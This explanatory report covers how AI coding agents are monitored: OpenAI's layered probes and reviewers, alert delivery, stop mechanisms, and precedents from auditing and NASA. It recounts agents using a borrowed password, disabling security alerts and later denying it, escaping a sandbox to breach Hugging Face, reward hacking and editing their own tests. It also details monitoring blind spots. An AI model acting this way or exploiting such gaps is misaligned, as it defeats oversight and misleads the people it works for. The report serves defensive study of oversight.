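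In a driving simulator, ProbGuard gave a warning before the violation in all seven test scenarios. The longest warning Wang and colleagues report, 38.66 seconds, came at a threshold of 70%, where ProbGuard also raised a false alarm on every safe drive. At 50%, it raised one on 75% of them. The 30% threshold was the only one with no false alarms, but its warnings came between 15.84 seconds and a hundredth of a second before the violation, and the shortest of these is too late to be useful.

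Thirty runs are also too few for a formal guarantee. Wang and colleagues calculate that they would need 185 to 1,016 recorded drives to be 95% confident that an estimate is within ten percentage points of the truth, or between 530 and about 100,000 household runs under a stricter method. The guarantee also assumes that the chosen states include everything relevant to what happens next. If a robot is more likely to forget the stove after three interruptions than after one, and the states don't include the number of interruptions, more data will not correct the estimate.

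This approach seems promising for agents that do similar jobs repeatedly. It's much harder to apply to a coding agent, which may repair a test system in the evening and rewrite a payment program the next morning. Security teams have the same problem with *anomaly detection*, which compares activity with past patterns. Help Net Security reports that in a survey by Abnormal AI, a security vendor, nearly half of the security professionals said their organisations were not at all effective at working out what normal agent behaviour looks like, while about two in five rated them very or extremely effective. An agent may choose steps that nobody specified and open systems that its user never opens. Whether that is suspicious depends on the task, which is usually described in a few sentences of ordinary language.

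### A language model as the judge

Developers use a language model as a monitor mainly because it can read those sentences. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the typical arrangement, in which one advanced AI agent reviews another's actions and the reasoning text used to plan them. The reviewer receives the transcript and instructions about what to look for, then writes a verdict.

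An early version of OpenAI's monitoring worked this way, using a single model. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reported in March that GPT-5.4 Thinking reviewed coding sessions after they had ended. It looked for behaviour that did not fit the user's intent or the company's security and compliance rules, and passed suspicious cases to people.

This kind of judgment works well in the case of the borrowed password, because the reviewer can compare the login with what the engineer asked for and doesn't need a rule about passwords in shared folders.

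*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Anthropic in which Claude assesses each conversation immediately after it responds. Its verdict states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, how urgently a person should look at it and whether Claude refused, with a one-sentence reason. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation and has to write only a few more words.

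With Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger AI classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false alarm rate of 1%. The 78% measures agreement between two AI judges, so it does not account for harmful conversations that both missed. Self-assessment is also aimed mainly at misuse by customers, and it is not a separate monitor in this report's sense, because the model that did the work also judges it. Still, Zhang and colleagues say that since June it has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed.

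A language model reviewer's verdict is harder to check than a rule's. The reviewer can reach different verdicts on the same record, as happened with Claude Code's Auto Mode, and text in the record can sway it. It also depends on how much the agent's actions and reasoning reveal. AISI's pre-release tests of models suggest that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

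### OpenAI's four layers

Having a capable model read everything in full would be expensive. On 29 October 2026 OpenAI described an internal system that spends little on most activity and more on whatever looks suspicious. It has four layers, numbered 0 to 3, and each passes only part of what it receives to the next.

Layer 0 consists of activation probes, which read the numbers a model computes as it runs. The simplest probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and flags the behaviour if the total is high enough. Engineers find the weights by comparing examples with and without the behaviour they want to detect. The model already computes these numbers, so a probe needs very little extra computation. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal when models *reward hack*, which means getting a high score without doing the task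 as intended, and describes probes that can detect the signal in real time. Goodfire sells tools for inspecting models, and these are its own results.

OpenAI has tuned its probes to catch as much misbehaviour as possible, even if this causes false alarms. But a probe trained on reward hacking may miss an agent's use of a borrowed password. Diario TI reports that OpenAI is still assessing whether its probes can detect unknown kinds of misbehaviour, so it also sends a random 5% of the unflagged traffic to Layer 1.

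Layer 1 is a language model that reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use, with the context the agent had when it acted. It looks for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate evaluations, according to NDTV Profit. For OpenAI's most advanced training runs and for internal work with Codex, its coding agent, Layer 1 runs at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to make room in its *context window*, the most text a model can take into account at once. A turn can last hours, so OpenAI is moving towards a check at least every 30 minutes.

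Layer 2 is an agent. It can read the available history across several context windows, look up the purpose of an evaluation, reconstruct the order of events, and write and run code in a closed environment to examine the evidence. OpenAI uses security investigators at this layer to look for incidents that may need an urgent response, such as an escape from a closed environment, and alignment investigators to look for behaviour that researchers should study even if it poses no immediate danger.

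Layer 3 compares the transcript with network logs, other telemetry and information from earlier incidents. The security investigator then decides whether to alert a person. Alignment reviewers compare reports from many cases to find serious failures and recurring patterns.

| Layer | What enters | What leaves | Which workloads skip it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: activation probes | The model's activations | All flagged activity and a random 5% of the rest | Advanced ("frontier") reinforcement learning runs and internal Codex traffic |
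| 1: model-based reviewer | Recent conversation, reasoning and tool use | Activity that the reviewer finds suspicious | None that OpenAI has named |
| 2: investigative agent | The suspicious activity, the agent's available history and the purpose of any evaluation | A security or alignment finding | None that OpenAI has named |
| 3: automated investigation | The finding, network logs, other telemetry and past incidents | A decision on whether to alert a person, and patterns across cases | Less sensitive workloads; for these, Layer 2's security investigator can alert people directly |

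Workloads that skip Layer 0 go straight to the language model, so they get more scrutiny. The sensitive workloads that go on to Layer 3 include internal Codex use, evaluations and reinforcement learning runs.

If the coding agent had borrowed the password inside OpenAI, the Layer 1 reviewer would have read its reasoning about the password after the turn ended. The Layer 2 investigator could have searched the earlier history for any sign that the password's owner had agreed. Layer 3 could then have found the login in the database server's own log, confirming that the agent had used the password and not just considered using it.

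How well each layer works is unknown outside the company. Diario TI notes that OpenAI's post gives no numerical detection rates, although the post reports that monitors built on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more than monitors built on two related models, Terra and Luna.

### Twenty incidents in a million runs

Several layers are necessary because serious incidents are so rare that even a very accurate monitor raises mostly false alarms. Suppose that agents complete 1,000,000 runs and that 20 of them contain a real incident. A single monitor with a detection rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 1% would find 19 of the 20, but it would also flag about 10,000 of the 999,980 harmless runs. Only about 1 in 500 of its alerts would point to a real incident.

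Now suppose that three layers check the runs in turn, each examining only what the previous layer flagged. The rates in this example are invented. The first layer detects 95% of real incidents and flags 2% of harmless runs. The second has rates of 90% and 1%, and the third 95% and 5%.

| After | Real incidents left | False alarms left |
|---|---|---|
| No layers | 20 | 999,980 harmless runs |
| First layer | 20 × 0.95 = 19 | 999,980 × 0.02 ≈ 20,000 |
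| Second layer | 19 × 0.90 = 17.1 | 20,000 × 0.01 = 200 |
| Third layer | 17.1 × 0.95 ≈ 16.2 | 200 × 0.05 = 10 |

People now receive about 26 alerts, of which 16 are real. One person could handle that many, and the costly third layer had to examine only about 217 runs. However, the system finds only 81% of the incidents, fewer than any layer would find alone, because all three layers must flag an incident before it reaches a person.

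A random sample like OpenAI's would raise the number of false alerts from 10 to about 35. The first layer leaves about 980,000 harmless runs unflagged, and a 5% sample would include 49,000 of them. The second layer would wrongly flag 490 of these, and the third would uphold about 25 of those flags. The sample would have only a 5% chance of including the one incident that the first layer missed, so it would be a very poor way to catch more incidents of a known kind.

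The sample is worth including because it can catch kinds of misbehaviour that the probes cannot detect. If the probes missed all 20 incidents, the system would find none without the sample. With it, each incident has a 5% chance of entering the sample and then an 85.5% chance of getting through the other two layers, so the chance that at least one of the 20 reaches a person is about 58%. One alert may be enough for engineers to learn what the probes are missing and search for the rest.

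All of this assumes that the layers make mistakes independently, which there are good reasons to doubt. Two monitors built from one developer's models, a common practice according to monika_j and Hobbhahn, may well flag the same harmless run. If the third layer upheld every false alarm from the second, people would get 200 false alerts instead of 10, and only about 8% of alerts would be real. In the worst case, the other two layers would also flag every harmless run that the second wrongly flagged, producing about 10,000 false alarms, hardly better than with a single monitor.

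If the layers tended to miss the same real incidents, they would miss fewer in total, because the later layers would miss few that the first had not already missed. With complete overlap, the three layers would find 18 of the 20 incidents instead of 16. Shared mistakes are still dangerous, though, because incidents often have a common cause. All 20 might come from one fault in one model, and a reviewer with the same fault might approve every one of them. A detection rate of 81% over many kinds of incident could then mean that the system finds nearly all of some kinds and none of others.

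A new layer therefore helps most if it differs from the earlier ones. It could use a model from another developer, but using different evidence may help more. OpenAI's Layer 3 is valuable for this reason. A reviewer and an investigator may both believe an agent's mistaken account of what a command did, but a network log does not depend on that account.

### What slips through

Layering also doesn't help detect an incident in which no single step looks wrong. An agent that handles customer complaints might copy a few customers' records into its workspace for each complaint. After several hundred complaints, the workspace could contain most of the customer database. Each copy was justified, so a reviewer that reads only the recent conversation would find nothing to flag. The investigator in Layer 2 could read the whole history, but it starts only after the reviewer flags something.

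This problem grows with the length of the task. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long-running work. The model's persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions, and OpenAI observed failures that its existing tests had missed. The company paused access, then restored it in limited form after changes that included monitoring the *trajectory*, the whole course of a run. A simple rule may work just as well when the danger can be counted. A limit of 200 customers' records in one workspace would stop the complaint agent, if someone had set that limit beforehand.

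Some harm is visible only when someone compares the activity of several agents. One agent may list a company's servers as part of an inventory and another may test whether a server accepts a certain login, each within its own task. Together they may be preparing a break-in. Diario TI reports that OpenAI's agents coordinated through an improvised message board during the Hugging Face incident. Important evidence therefore lay in the exchange between agents. When OpenAI replayed the incident through its new monitors, they produced an alert about 30 minutes after the first escape. But an escape from a closed environment can be visible in one agent's records, and agents that coordinate without such an obvious violation would be harder to detect.

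Reading all the transcripts together is hardly possible. The software company with 300 instances at work in one night would have 44,850 pairs of transcripts to compare, and many more groups of three. Monitors need a quicker way to find runs that belong together, such as looking for a shared file, account or destination. Agents that belong to other companies are even harder to monitor because, as Ferrando notes, a monitor may receive a remote agent's status updates without being able to see its internal workings.

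Anthropic has begun to offer its customers monitoring that looks across multiple requests. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) explains that the company's earlier safeguards for customers who don't allow it to keep their data screened each request separately. Separate screening is a poor defence against an operation like the one Anthropic documented in September, in which an agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. The new service stores conversations in the customer's own cloud account so that automated systems can search for patterns across them.

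The hardest cases may be those in which an agent uses a permitted tool for a purpose nobody intended. An attack on a server may be a crime or the assigned task in a cybersecurity evaluation, which is why OpenAI's investigator checks what an evaluation is for. Everyday assignments are less clear. The engineer who wanted her tests repaired by morning did not mention passwords, so the reviewer has to work out what she would have allowed. Two sensible people might disagree about a milder case, such as restarting a colleague's program. The agent that switched off OpenAI's security alerts had misread an instruction that a person would probably have understood, and a reviewer that misread it the same way would have found nothing wrong.

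## Why reports should not pass through the monitored agent

Suppose the monitor in the borrowed-password case flags the login within minutes. The finding still has to reach someone who can act on it, and a company can easily send it through the agent by accident. If the monitoring program prints its warning in the shell, the agent receives it as part of the command's output. The engineer, asleep at home, will learn of it only if the agent mentions it in its closing message.

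Few developers keep a record that would show them what an agent left out of its report. In a survey reported in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), only 41 of 203 developers (20%) said they logged or audited their agents' actions. More than half inspected changes to the code, but this would not reveal that an agent had logged in under a colleague's name. People who cannot judge the code depend even more on the agent's account. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) describes a woman without formal training in software engineering who used a coding agent as the main developer of a healthcare platform that she could not have built alone.

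### What can happen to a report on the way

A monitored agent that relays a report can drop, delay or reword it, or add its own explanation, even without intending to deceive.

The agent might drop the warning about the password because the engineer likes short messages and the login is already over. It might also misunderstand what it is allowed to do. The Straits Times reports that the two OpenAI agents that weakened the company's monitoring in October 2026 took routine coding instructions as permission, and that one of them later wrongly denied it. The newspaper also reports that OpenAI is testing whether its models tend to avoid being monitored.

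An agent can also delay a warning without any bad intent. It may plan to mention the warning when it finishes its task, but still have six hours of work left. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applies methods from industries such as aviation and nuclear power to an imaginary AI company whose coding agents work on the company's own software. One hazard it identifies is an order to stop an agent that comes only after the agent has done the harm. This can happen because people take too long to decide, or because the signal is held in a queue or lost before it reaches them.

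How much delay matters depends on the incident. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that when OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face break-in through its new monitors, the alert came more than 30 hours before the point at which the agents had breached Hugging Face's systems. An intermediary that held the alert for a day would have used up most of that time, and one that held it for two days would have passed it on too late to prevent the breach. The password case left no such margin, because the login took a second.

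Rewording is harder to notice. Agents routinely shorten text, including accounts of their own work. The monitor's alert might read, "The agent logged in to the database under the account of an engineer who has nothing to do with this task." The agent's closing message might reduce this to "resolved a credentials issue". That phrase is accurate, but no one reading it would think to contact the engineer.

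Lastly, the agent may deliver the alert word for word but first spend three paragraphs explaining that the password was in a shared folder, that the tests had to run by morning and that the login changed no data. The engineer may then judge the alert more leniently than she would have without the introduction.

### What people can learn from silence

When an agent drops or rewords a report, people lose information, and information theory sets a limit on how much they can recover. *Mutual information* is the average amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It is measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin.

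Let *X* be what happened, *Y* everything the agent has that bears on it, including the monitor's alert, and *Z* the message that people receive. If the agent is the only route, *Z* can depend on *X* only through *Y*. The *data processing inequality*, a standard theorem, then applies:

*I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)*

People cannot get more information about the events from the agent's message than the agent had. If the agent leaves something out, they cannot recover it by reading the message more carefully or by giving the message to a more capable model.

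The proof takes two steps. Mathematicians can split the information that *Y* and *Z* together contain about *X* in either order:

*I(X; Y) + I(X; Z given Y) = I(X; Z) + I(X; Y given Z)*

The second term on the left is zero because the agent made *Z* from *Y*, so someone who already had *Y* would learn nothing more about the events from *Z*. The last term on the right can't be negative, so *I(X; Z)* can't exceed *I(X; Y)*. That last term measures the loss, which is the information the agent had that people did not receive.

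The theorem also applies to the monitor, whose alert can contain no more information about the events than the records it examined. A direct reporting channel therefore removes one place where information can be lost, but it doesn't improve a poor monitor. An agent that copied each alert faithfully would lose nothing, so the case for a direct channel depends on how much information people would lose with a less faithful agent, and on whether they would notice.

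Suppose 1% of an agent's runs contain an incident, and the monitor detects 90% of incidents and raises no false alarms. In 10,000 runs, 100 contain an incident and the monitor sends 90 alerts. With a direct channel, people hear nothing about the other 9,910 runs, 10 of which contain an incident the monitor missed. A run with no alert therefore has a 10 in 9,910 chance, or 0.10%, of containing an incident.

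Now suppose that the alerts go through the agent, which passes on only half of them. People receive 45 alerts and hear nothing about 9,955 runs, of which 55 contain an incident. Silence now leaves a chance of 0.55%. In general, if *p* is the share of runs with an incident, *d* the detection rate and *r* the share of alerts that the agent passes on, then:

*chance of an incident after silence = p(1 − dr) / (1 − pdr)*

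| Share of alerts passed on | Alerts received in 10,000 runs | Chance of an incident after silence | Information per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 90 | 0.10% | 0.069 bits |
| Nine in ten | 81 | 0.19% | 0.061 bits |
| Half | 45 | 0.55% | 0.032 bits |
| None | 0 | 1.00% | 0 bits |

Before any report arrives, the uncertainty about a run is 0.081 bits, and a direct channel from the monitor removes about 86% of it. If the monitored agent relays the reports and passes on only half the alerts, the reader gets less than half as much information as from the direct channel, because the missing alerts also leave more uncertainty about runs with no alert.

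The people who receive the alerts cannot tell that the chance of an incident when no alert arrives is 0.55%. They would receive the same 45 alerts in 10,000 runs if only 0.5% of runs contained an incident and the agent passed on every alert. Staff who trusted the agent would therefore conclude that incidents were half as common as they really are, and would put the chance of an incident when no alert arrives at 0.05%, one eleventh of the true figure.

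The example understates the risk by assuming that the agent loses alerts at random. An agent that has misread an instruction is more likely to lose every alert of one kind. If it drops all the alerts about borrowed passwords and passes on the rest, people won't find out about the borrowed passwords, however much they learn about other incidents.

### When the agent explains its own work

Adding an explanation to a report removes nothing from it, so the theorem gives no reason to object. The worry is that readers are prone to *anchoring*, the psychological tendency to stay close to the first figure or account they come across, even after seeing evidence against it.

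Carlucci and colleagues expect this to happen when people review code written by agents. One of their methods, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, examines how ordinary variations in several parts of an organisation can combine to create a danger even when no part has failed. They divided the work around a coding agent into six functions, including writing the code, reviewing it and monitoring the agent. The review depends on input from four of the others at roughly the same time: the developer's request to accept the change, the agent's code with its explanation, the company's rules and the monitor's risk score.

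The reviewer receives the agent's code and explanation together, and reads the explanation before the code or alongside it. The reviewer then tends to check that the code does what the agent intended instead of judging it afresh. According to Carlucci and colleagues, this anchoring affects careful reviewers as well as hasty ones.

When monitoring is asynchronous, the monitor's score may arrive after a person has already accepted the code. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* reports a delay of about 30 minutes at OpenAI. The reviewer therefore sees the agent's account first and the monitor's independent assessment later, if at all. A reviewer prone to anchoring is then likely to give the agent's account too much weight.

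The argument is plausible, but nobody has yet measured the effect in this setting. Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents about how monitoring is supposed to operate, and they say only developers have the operational data needed to confirm how severe the anchoring is. They also used a language model to suggest candidate patterns. A company could easily test the effect by giving two groups of reviewers the same flawed changes, attaching the agent's explanation for only one group, and counting how many flaws each group found.

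Besides writing messages, an agent can explain its work through the tests, comments and documentation it produces, which reviewers use to decide whether new code looks normal. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* points out that coding agents may even modify their own tests. Carlucci and colleagues warn that, over months, an agent's systematic biases can enter the tests that are supposed to catch them. A reviewer who disregards the agent's messages and relies on the tests may therefore still be relying on the agent.

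Reviewers still need the agent's explanations. In the survey of 203 developers, 53% said they concentrated on understanding the approach behind a change, and 69% agreed that reading agents' code line by line could not keep up with the amount of it. Rather than abolishing explanations, reviewers could open them only after looking at the task, the code and any finding from the monitor, and writing down a provisional view. This takes extra time, so it makes most sense for changes to passwords, permissions or the monitoring itself.

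### An alert path that people can rely on

A sound alert path starts with a list of recipients that the agent's account cannot change. OpenAI lets customers who build on its models receive alerts through a *webhook*, an address on the customer's own systems that accepts automatic messages. The agent plays no part in delivering them. But if the customer uses a coding agent to maintain the program behind that address, an agent could again interfere with the alerts. This matters most for one type of request, where OpenAI's system can send an alert but does not automatically stop the conversation, so the agent carries on if the alert goes missing.

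Each alert should include the original evidence, such as the line from the database server's log, so that the recipient does not depend on anyone's wording. The monitoring system's summaries should include it too. At Anthropic, according to Help Net Security, people review roughly thirty summaries a week from the monitoring of internal coding agents. A summary from a separate process is safer than one from the monitored agent, but it may leave out just as much, so the reader needs a quick way to reach the transcript.

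Alerts also need sequential numbers. If alerts 41 and 43 arrive, the recipient knows that 42 is missing and can look for it in the monitor's tamper-evident log. But if the latest alert is missing, numbering doesn't reveal the gap until a later one arrives. So the monitor can also send a short "still working" signal at regular intervals, with the number of its last alert. If the signal gives the number 42 and the recipient has only received alerts up to 41, the recipient can start searching at once.

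If the signals stop, that is itself an alarm, and someone has to decide how soon to raise it. Suppose the monitor sends a signal every five minutes, or 288 a day, and the network loses 1% of them at random. Raising an alarm after every missing signal would produce about three false alarms a day, and staff would soon ignore them. Waiting for two missing signals in a row would reduce that to about one a month, and staff would still hear about a real breakdown within about ten minutes.

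The monitor itself has to send the "still working" signal, after it has completed a check. A separate program that sent the signal every five minutes would keep sending it after the monitor had crashed.

An alert may reach the right server and sit unread all weekend, so a person should acknowledge every serious alert, and the system should call the next person on the list if nobody does. OpenAI has a stricter rule for training runs and evaluations in which models at least as capable as Sol use tools. If the monitoring system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. People are often unsure in the first half hour, so requiring them to stop the work when in doubt seems the right default.

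The rule still depends on people doing what the company expects of them. According to The Stack's *OpenAI released the full Hugging Face report*, OpenAI teams failed to raise alarms about misaligned agent activity in late May, well over a month before the break-in. The data processing inequality applies to staff who pass on reports just as it does to agents. An acknowledgement should therefore record what the person decided and why, so that others can later see where a report stopped.

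Test alerts show whether the path works from end to end. Staff place a harmless imitation of an incident among the records that the monitor reads and check that the alert reaches the person on call. The test has to start with those records because a message typed directly into the paging system would test neither the monitor nor its connection to that system. Tests also let staff estimate the share of alerts that get through, which they could not work out from real alerts. If a path lost half of all alerts at random, the chance of 20 test alerts in a row arriving would be about one in a million.

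Smaller losses take more tests to detect. After 20 successful tests, staff can be 95% confident only that the path loses fewer than about 14% of alerts. After a year of successful daily tests, that figure falls below 1%. These figures hold only if the path handles tests and real alerts the same way, so the tests should imitate several kinds of incident.

### Stopping when alerts cannot get through

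If the reporting path breaks while the agent is working, the agent should stop until someone repairs the path. In November 2026 OpenAI announced a system that could enforce this. *Control Room* describes a central service that tracks every job that uses a model in the company's research and can halt any of them. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that each job gets an identification number from Control Room and must present it whenever it needs output from a model. The software that runs the model then checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. When a monitoring system triggers a stop, Control Room records the job as terminated, and the model produces nothing more for it.

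A stop takes effect within 35 seconds. The delay comes from a cache of recent answers, which OpenAI uses because there are too many requests to check each one afresh. The company is working to remove it.

OpenAI placed the check in the software that runs the models because the code of individual research jobs is decentralised and changes often. This placement also suits coding agents, which may be editing that code. If Control Room becomes unavailable, the models refuse all requests, which engineers call *failing closed*.

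A company could extend the same principle to its alerts. The system that receives them would request a stop to the agent's job whenever the "still working" signals ceased or nobody acknowledged a serious alert in time. This would stop only the model. Any script the agent had already started would keep running until it finished or somebody shut it down, so the stop should also cut off the agent's machine and disable its passwords.

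The drawback is that a fault in the alert path now interrupts useful work. A path that works 99.9% of the time is down for nearly nine hours a year, and a company that loses nine hours of work from three hundred agents will be tempted to switch the rule off. If the company adds a second path that is equally reliable and fails independently, both will be down together for only about 32 seconds a year. But two paths that depend on the same login service or office network may well fail together.

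### What the agent may add

Keeping the agent out of the delivery also has a drawback, because the agent may have context that the monitor lacks. Suppose the owner of the password had told the agent the week before, in a conversation the monitor had no record of, that it could use his account for repairs. The login would then be a false alarm. The agent could clear it up in one sentence, while the security staff might spend an hour on it in the middle of the night. OpenAI tells customers that its monitoring may flag legitimate activity. If most alerts are false, a rule that keeps the agent silent would waste a lot of staff time.

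But this is only a reason to let the agent comment on a report. It does not have to carry the report as well, much as a person who is the subject of a complaint may answer it without being the one who delivers it. The mathematics supports the distinction. If *Y* is now the alert on its own and *C* the agent's comment, then someone who receives both has:

*I(X; Y, C) = I(X; Y) + I(X; C given Y)*

The last term cannot be negative, so a comment can reduce the available information only if it replaces the alert rather than accompanying it.

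Because of anchoring, more information does not always lead to a better decision. The alert should go out without waiting for the agent's comment, which should follow separately, labeled as the agent's own claim. The responder should read the comment only after looking at the evidence, and the agent should not be able to close the alert. In a serious case, the responder may also want to pause the instance before asking it anything. This loses little, because the transcript already contains the reasoning that led to the login.

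A responder should also be careful about how much weight to give a harmless explanation from the agent. In the three-layer example, 16 of the 26 alerts were real and 10 were false. Suppose that the agent can comment on each alert, and that it claims to have had permission in 90% of the false alarms and 60% of the real incidents. It may make the claim in real incidents because an agent that has misread an instruction will sincerely believe that it had permission. The claim would then accompany about 9.6 real incidents and 9 false alarms, so reading it should lower the responder's estimate of the chance of a real incident from 62% to 52%.

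The agent's comment is useful mainly because it contains claims the responder can check. If the agent claims that the owner lent it the password last Tuesday, the responder can search for that conversation or call the owner. The owner's answer is far better evidence than the agent's claim, and it does not come through the agent.

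## Precedents and economic theory of reporting past the chain of command

In most organisations, employees pass information to their immediate superior, who passes it to the next one up. This *chain of command* can fail when a report is about the superior, who can lose or reword it just as a monitored agent can. Organisations have therefore long allowed certain people to report past the superior. Accounting, company law and spaceflight each have written rules for doing so, which can be compared with those for a monitor's direct reporting channel. Economists have also studied the drawbacks of such channels, and some of their results favour the chain of command.

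### Internal auditors and the board

Internal auditors are employees who check how well their own company controls its money and risks. The managers they examine may be able to cut their budget or dismiss them. Auditors have followed their professional body's standards since 1978, according to the Institute of Internal Auditors' *Tone at the Top* (2024). The current version took effect in January 2025 and added a part on the board of directors' duties, according to the accounting firm BDO's *Global Internal Audit Standards 2024*.

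The Institute of Internal Auditors' *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) require the board to set up a direct reporting relationship with the chief auditor. The board authorises the chief auditor's appointment and removal, and approves the audit plan and budget. The two should meet without management at least once a year, and preferably every quarter. The chief auditor must confirm to the board each year that the auditors are still independent, and describe any incident that may have compromised their independence.

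The chief auditor usually also reports to a manager, preferably the chief executive, on administrative matters such as expenses. According to the standards, some such arrangements may weaken the auditor's independence, for example when the chief auditor reports to the chief financial officer and also audits the treasury, which that officer runs. A chief auditor who temporarily takes on duties in another area must leave audits of that area to an independent outsider during the assignment and for 12 months afterward.

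Internal auditors can uncover misstated accounts, as they did at WorldCom, an American telephone company. In May 2002 Cynthia Cooper, its head of internal audit, brought forward an audit planned for later that year. She found that the company had moved some of the costs of using other firms' networks into its capital accounts, which made them look like investments instead of expenses. According to the company's statement to the SEC, the American stock market regulator, she discussed the entries with Scott Sullivan, the chief financial officer. The Los Angeles Times' *WorldCom Pins Fault for Errors on Ex-CFO* (2002) reports that the company fired Sullivan on 25 June and that the SEC accused it of hiding $3.9 billion in expenses.

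This case shows that internal auditors can uncover wrongdoing near the top of a large company, although the transfers had begun in 2001. We cannot infer from one success how often auditors fail or how much their reporting line helps. The standards do not provide that evidence either. The records suggested in them for documenting compliance, such as minutes of board meetings, prove that a meeting took place but not that the auditors found more because of it.

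### Complaints to the audit committee

The United States passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after a series of corporate scandals. Section 301 sets rules for the *audit committee*, a group of directors who oversee a company's accounts. According to the law firm Simpson Thacher, every member must be independent, and the committee must itself appoint, pay and oversee the company's outside auditors. Stock exchanges may not list a company that breaks these rules.

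The committee must also set up procedures for "the receipt, retention, and treatment of complaints" about accounting and auditing (the Act, quoted in Journal of Accountancy, 2010). Employees must be able to submit their concerns confidentially and anonymously. An employee who finds false figures can therefore report them even if the employee's own manager ordered them. Section 806 of the Act prohibits publicly traded companies from retaliating against whistleblowers in securities fraud cases and lets employees sue companies that do.

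A complaint need not go straight to the directors, and someone else may well read it first. The law firm Perkins Coie advises companies to decide which people or departments will run the complaint procedures, and to hire an outside firm to take anonymous complaints if necessary. The committee reviews and approves the procedures.

The Act has a larger gap in how committees must handle the complaints they receive. Law Journal Newsletters' *What to Do When an Audit Committee Complaint Arrives* (2005) points out that neither the Act nor the stock exchange rules specify what the committee must do with a complaint. The word "treatment" implies that it must do something, but a committee that read a serious complaint and filed it away could claim to have followed its procedures.

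The number of complaints is a poor measure of how well section 301 works. A company may receive none because its accounts are honest or because its employees do not trust the channel, and an increase may mean more fraud or more trust. Staff who monitor AI agents can avoid part of this problem by sending test alerts. A company could also test its complaint line, but this would show only that complaints arrive, not that frightened employees would make them.

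### An engineering authority outside the shuttle programme

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth in February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. According to NASA, debris from the structure joining the shuttle to its fuel tank had struck the left wing during launch. The official investigators blamed the organisation as well as the debris. Warwick writes in Flightglobal that they found a "broken safety culture" in which cost and schedule had taken priority over safety. One investigator, Stephen Turcotte, said that the programme should not decide its own margins.

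The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Recommendations* called for an independent Technical Engineering Authority. It would set the shuttle's technical standards, run the system for reporting hazards and independently verify that each shuttle was ready for launch. Only this authority could grant a *waiver*, or permission to fly without meeting a standard. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost.

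The authority would also decide what counted as an anomaly. Another of the board's recommendations shows why this matters. The board told Kennedy Space Center and its contractor to stop using categories such as "processing debris" for loose objects and to return to the industry's standard definition. A programme that can rename a hazard can reduce the number of hazards on record without removing any. A team that runs AI agents could do the same by reclassifying borrowed passwords as "credential reuse" and telling the monitor to ignore them.

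This authority would have more power than an audit committee's complaint line, which only receives reports. A programme manager who wanted to launch despite a broken standard would need permission from engineers who gained nothing from an on-time launch. This is closer to blocking monitoring of AI agents than to asynchronous monitoring.

In its own follow-up to the investigation, NASA also concluded that its safety and engineering organisations lacked authority and independence. In its plan for carrying out the recommendations, NASA (2004) reported that a new Engineering and Safety Center was providing independent testing, analysis and review. This is useful, but a centre that only reviews decisions has less power than an authority that can refuse a waiver.

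The shuttle's later record cannot show whether any of this made it safer. After losing two shuttles in 113 flights, NASA flew 22 more without a loss before retiring the fleet in 2011. Even if the risk had stayed at 2 in 113, the chance of 22 safe flights in a row would have been about 68%. NASA also changed the fuel tank and inspections, so even a much longer safe record would not have shown what the independent engineers contributed.

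### The price of a supervisor's silence

An independent monitor may still have reasons to keep quiet. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985; journal version 1986) models this problem and argues that coalitions within an organisation can greatly reduce both supervision and communication.

The model has a *principal*, who owns the business, an *agent*, here a person, who does the work, and a *supervisor*, who watches the agent for the principal. How much the agent produces depends partly on effort and partly on conditions that the principal cannot observe. When conditions are good, the agent can work less and blame the poor result on bad conditions. The supervisor sometimes obtains proof of the real conditions, and can hide that proof but cannot forge it.

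Suppose that the agent would gain 10 if the supervisor hid the proof. The agent would then be willing to pay up to 10 for silence. A secret payment usually loses some of its value on the way, because the two have to disguise it or replace money with favours. If it keeps 60% of its value, the most the supervisor can receive is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The principal can therefore prevent the deal by paying the supervisor at least 6 for reporting the proof:

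*reward for reporting ≥ share of value kept × agent's stake*

If the reward were only 5, the agent could pay the supervisor 9 to stay silent. The supervisor would value that payment at 5.4 and do better by accepting it, and the agent would still gain 1. With a reward of 6, the agent would have to give up its whole gain to match the reward. A slightly higher reward makes reporting strictly better for the supervisor.

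| Agent's stake | Share of value kept | Smallest reward that prevents the deal |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 10 |
| 10 | 60% | 6 |
| 10 | 20% | 2 |
| 5 | 60% | 3 |
| 20 | 60% | 12 |

The principal can pay more for reports, make secret payments harder, or reduce what the agent stands to lose. Harsher punishment may deter misconduct, but it also makes the supervisor's silence more valuable to the agent, so the supervisor needs a larger reward for reporting.

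Checking the supervisor's work also helps. Suppose a second reviewer would discover the hidden proof 20% of the time, and the supervisor would then lose 15. If the supervisor cares only about the average result, silence now carries an expected loss of 3, so the reward needed falls from 6 to 3.

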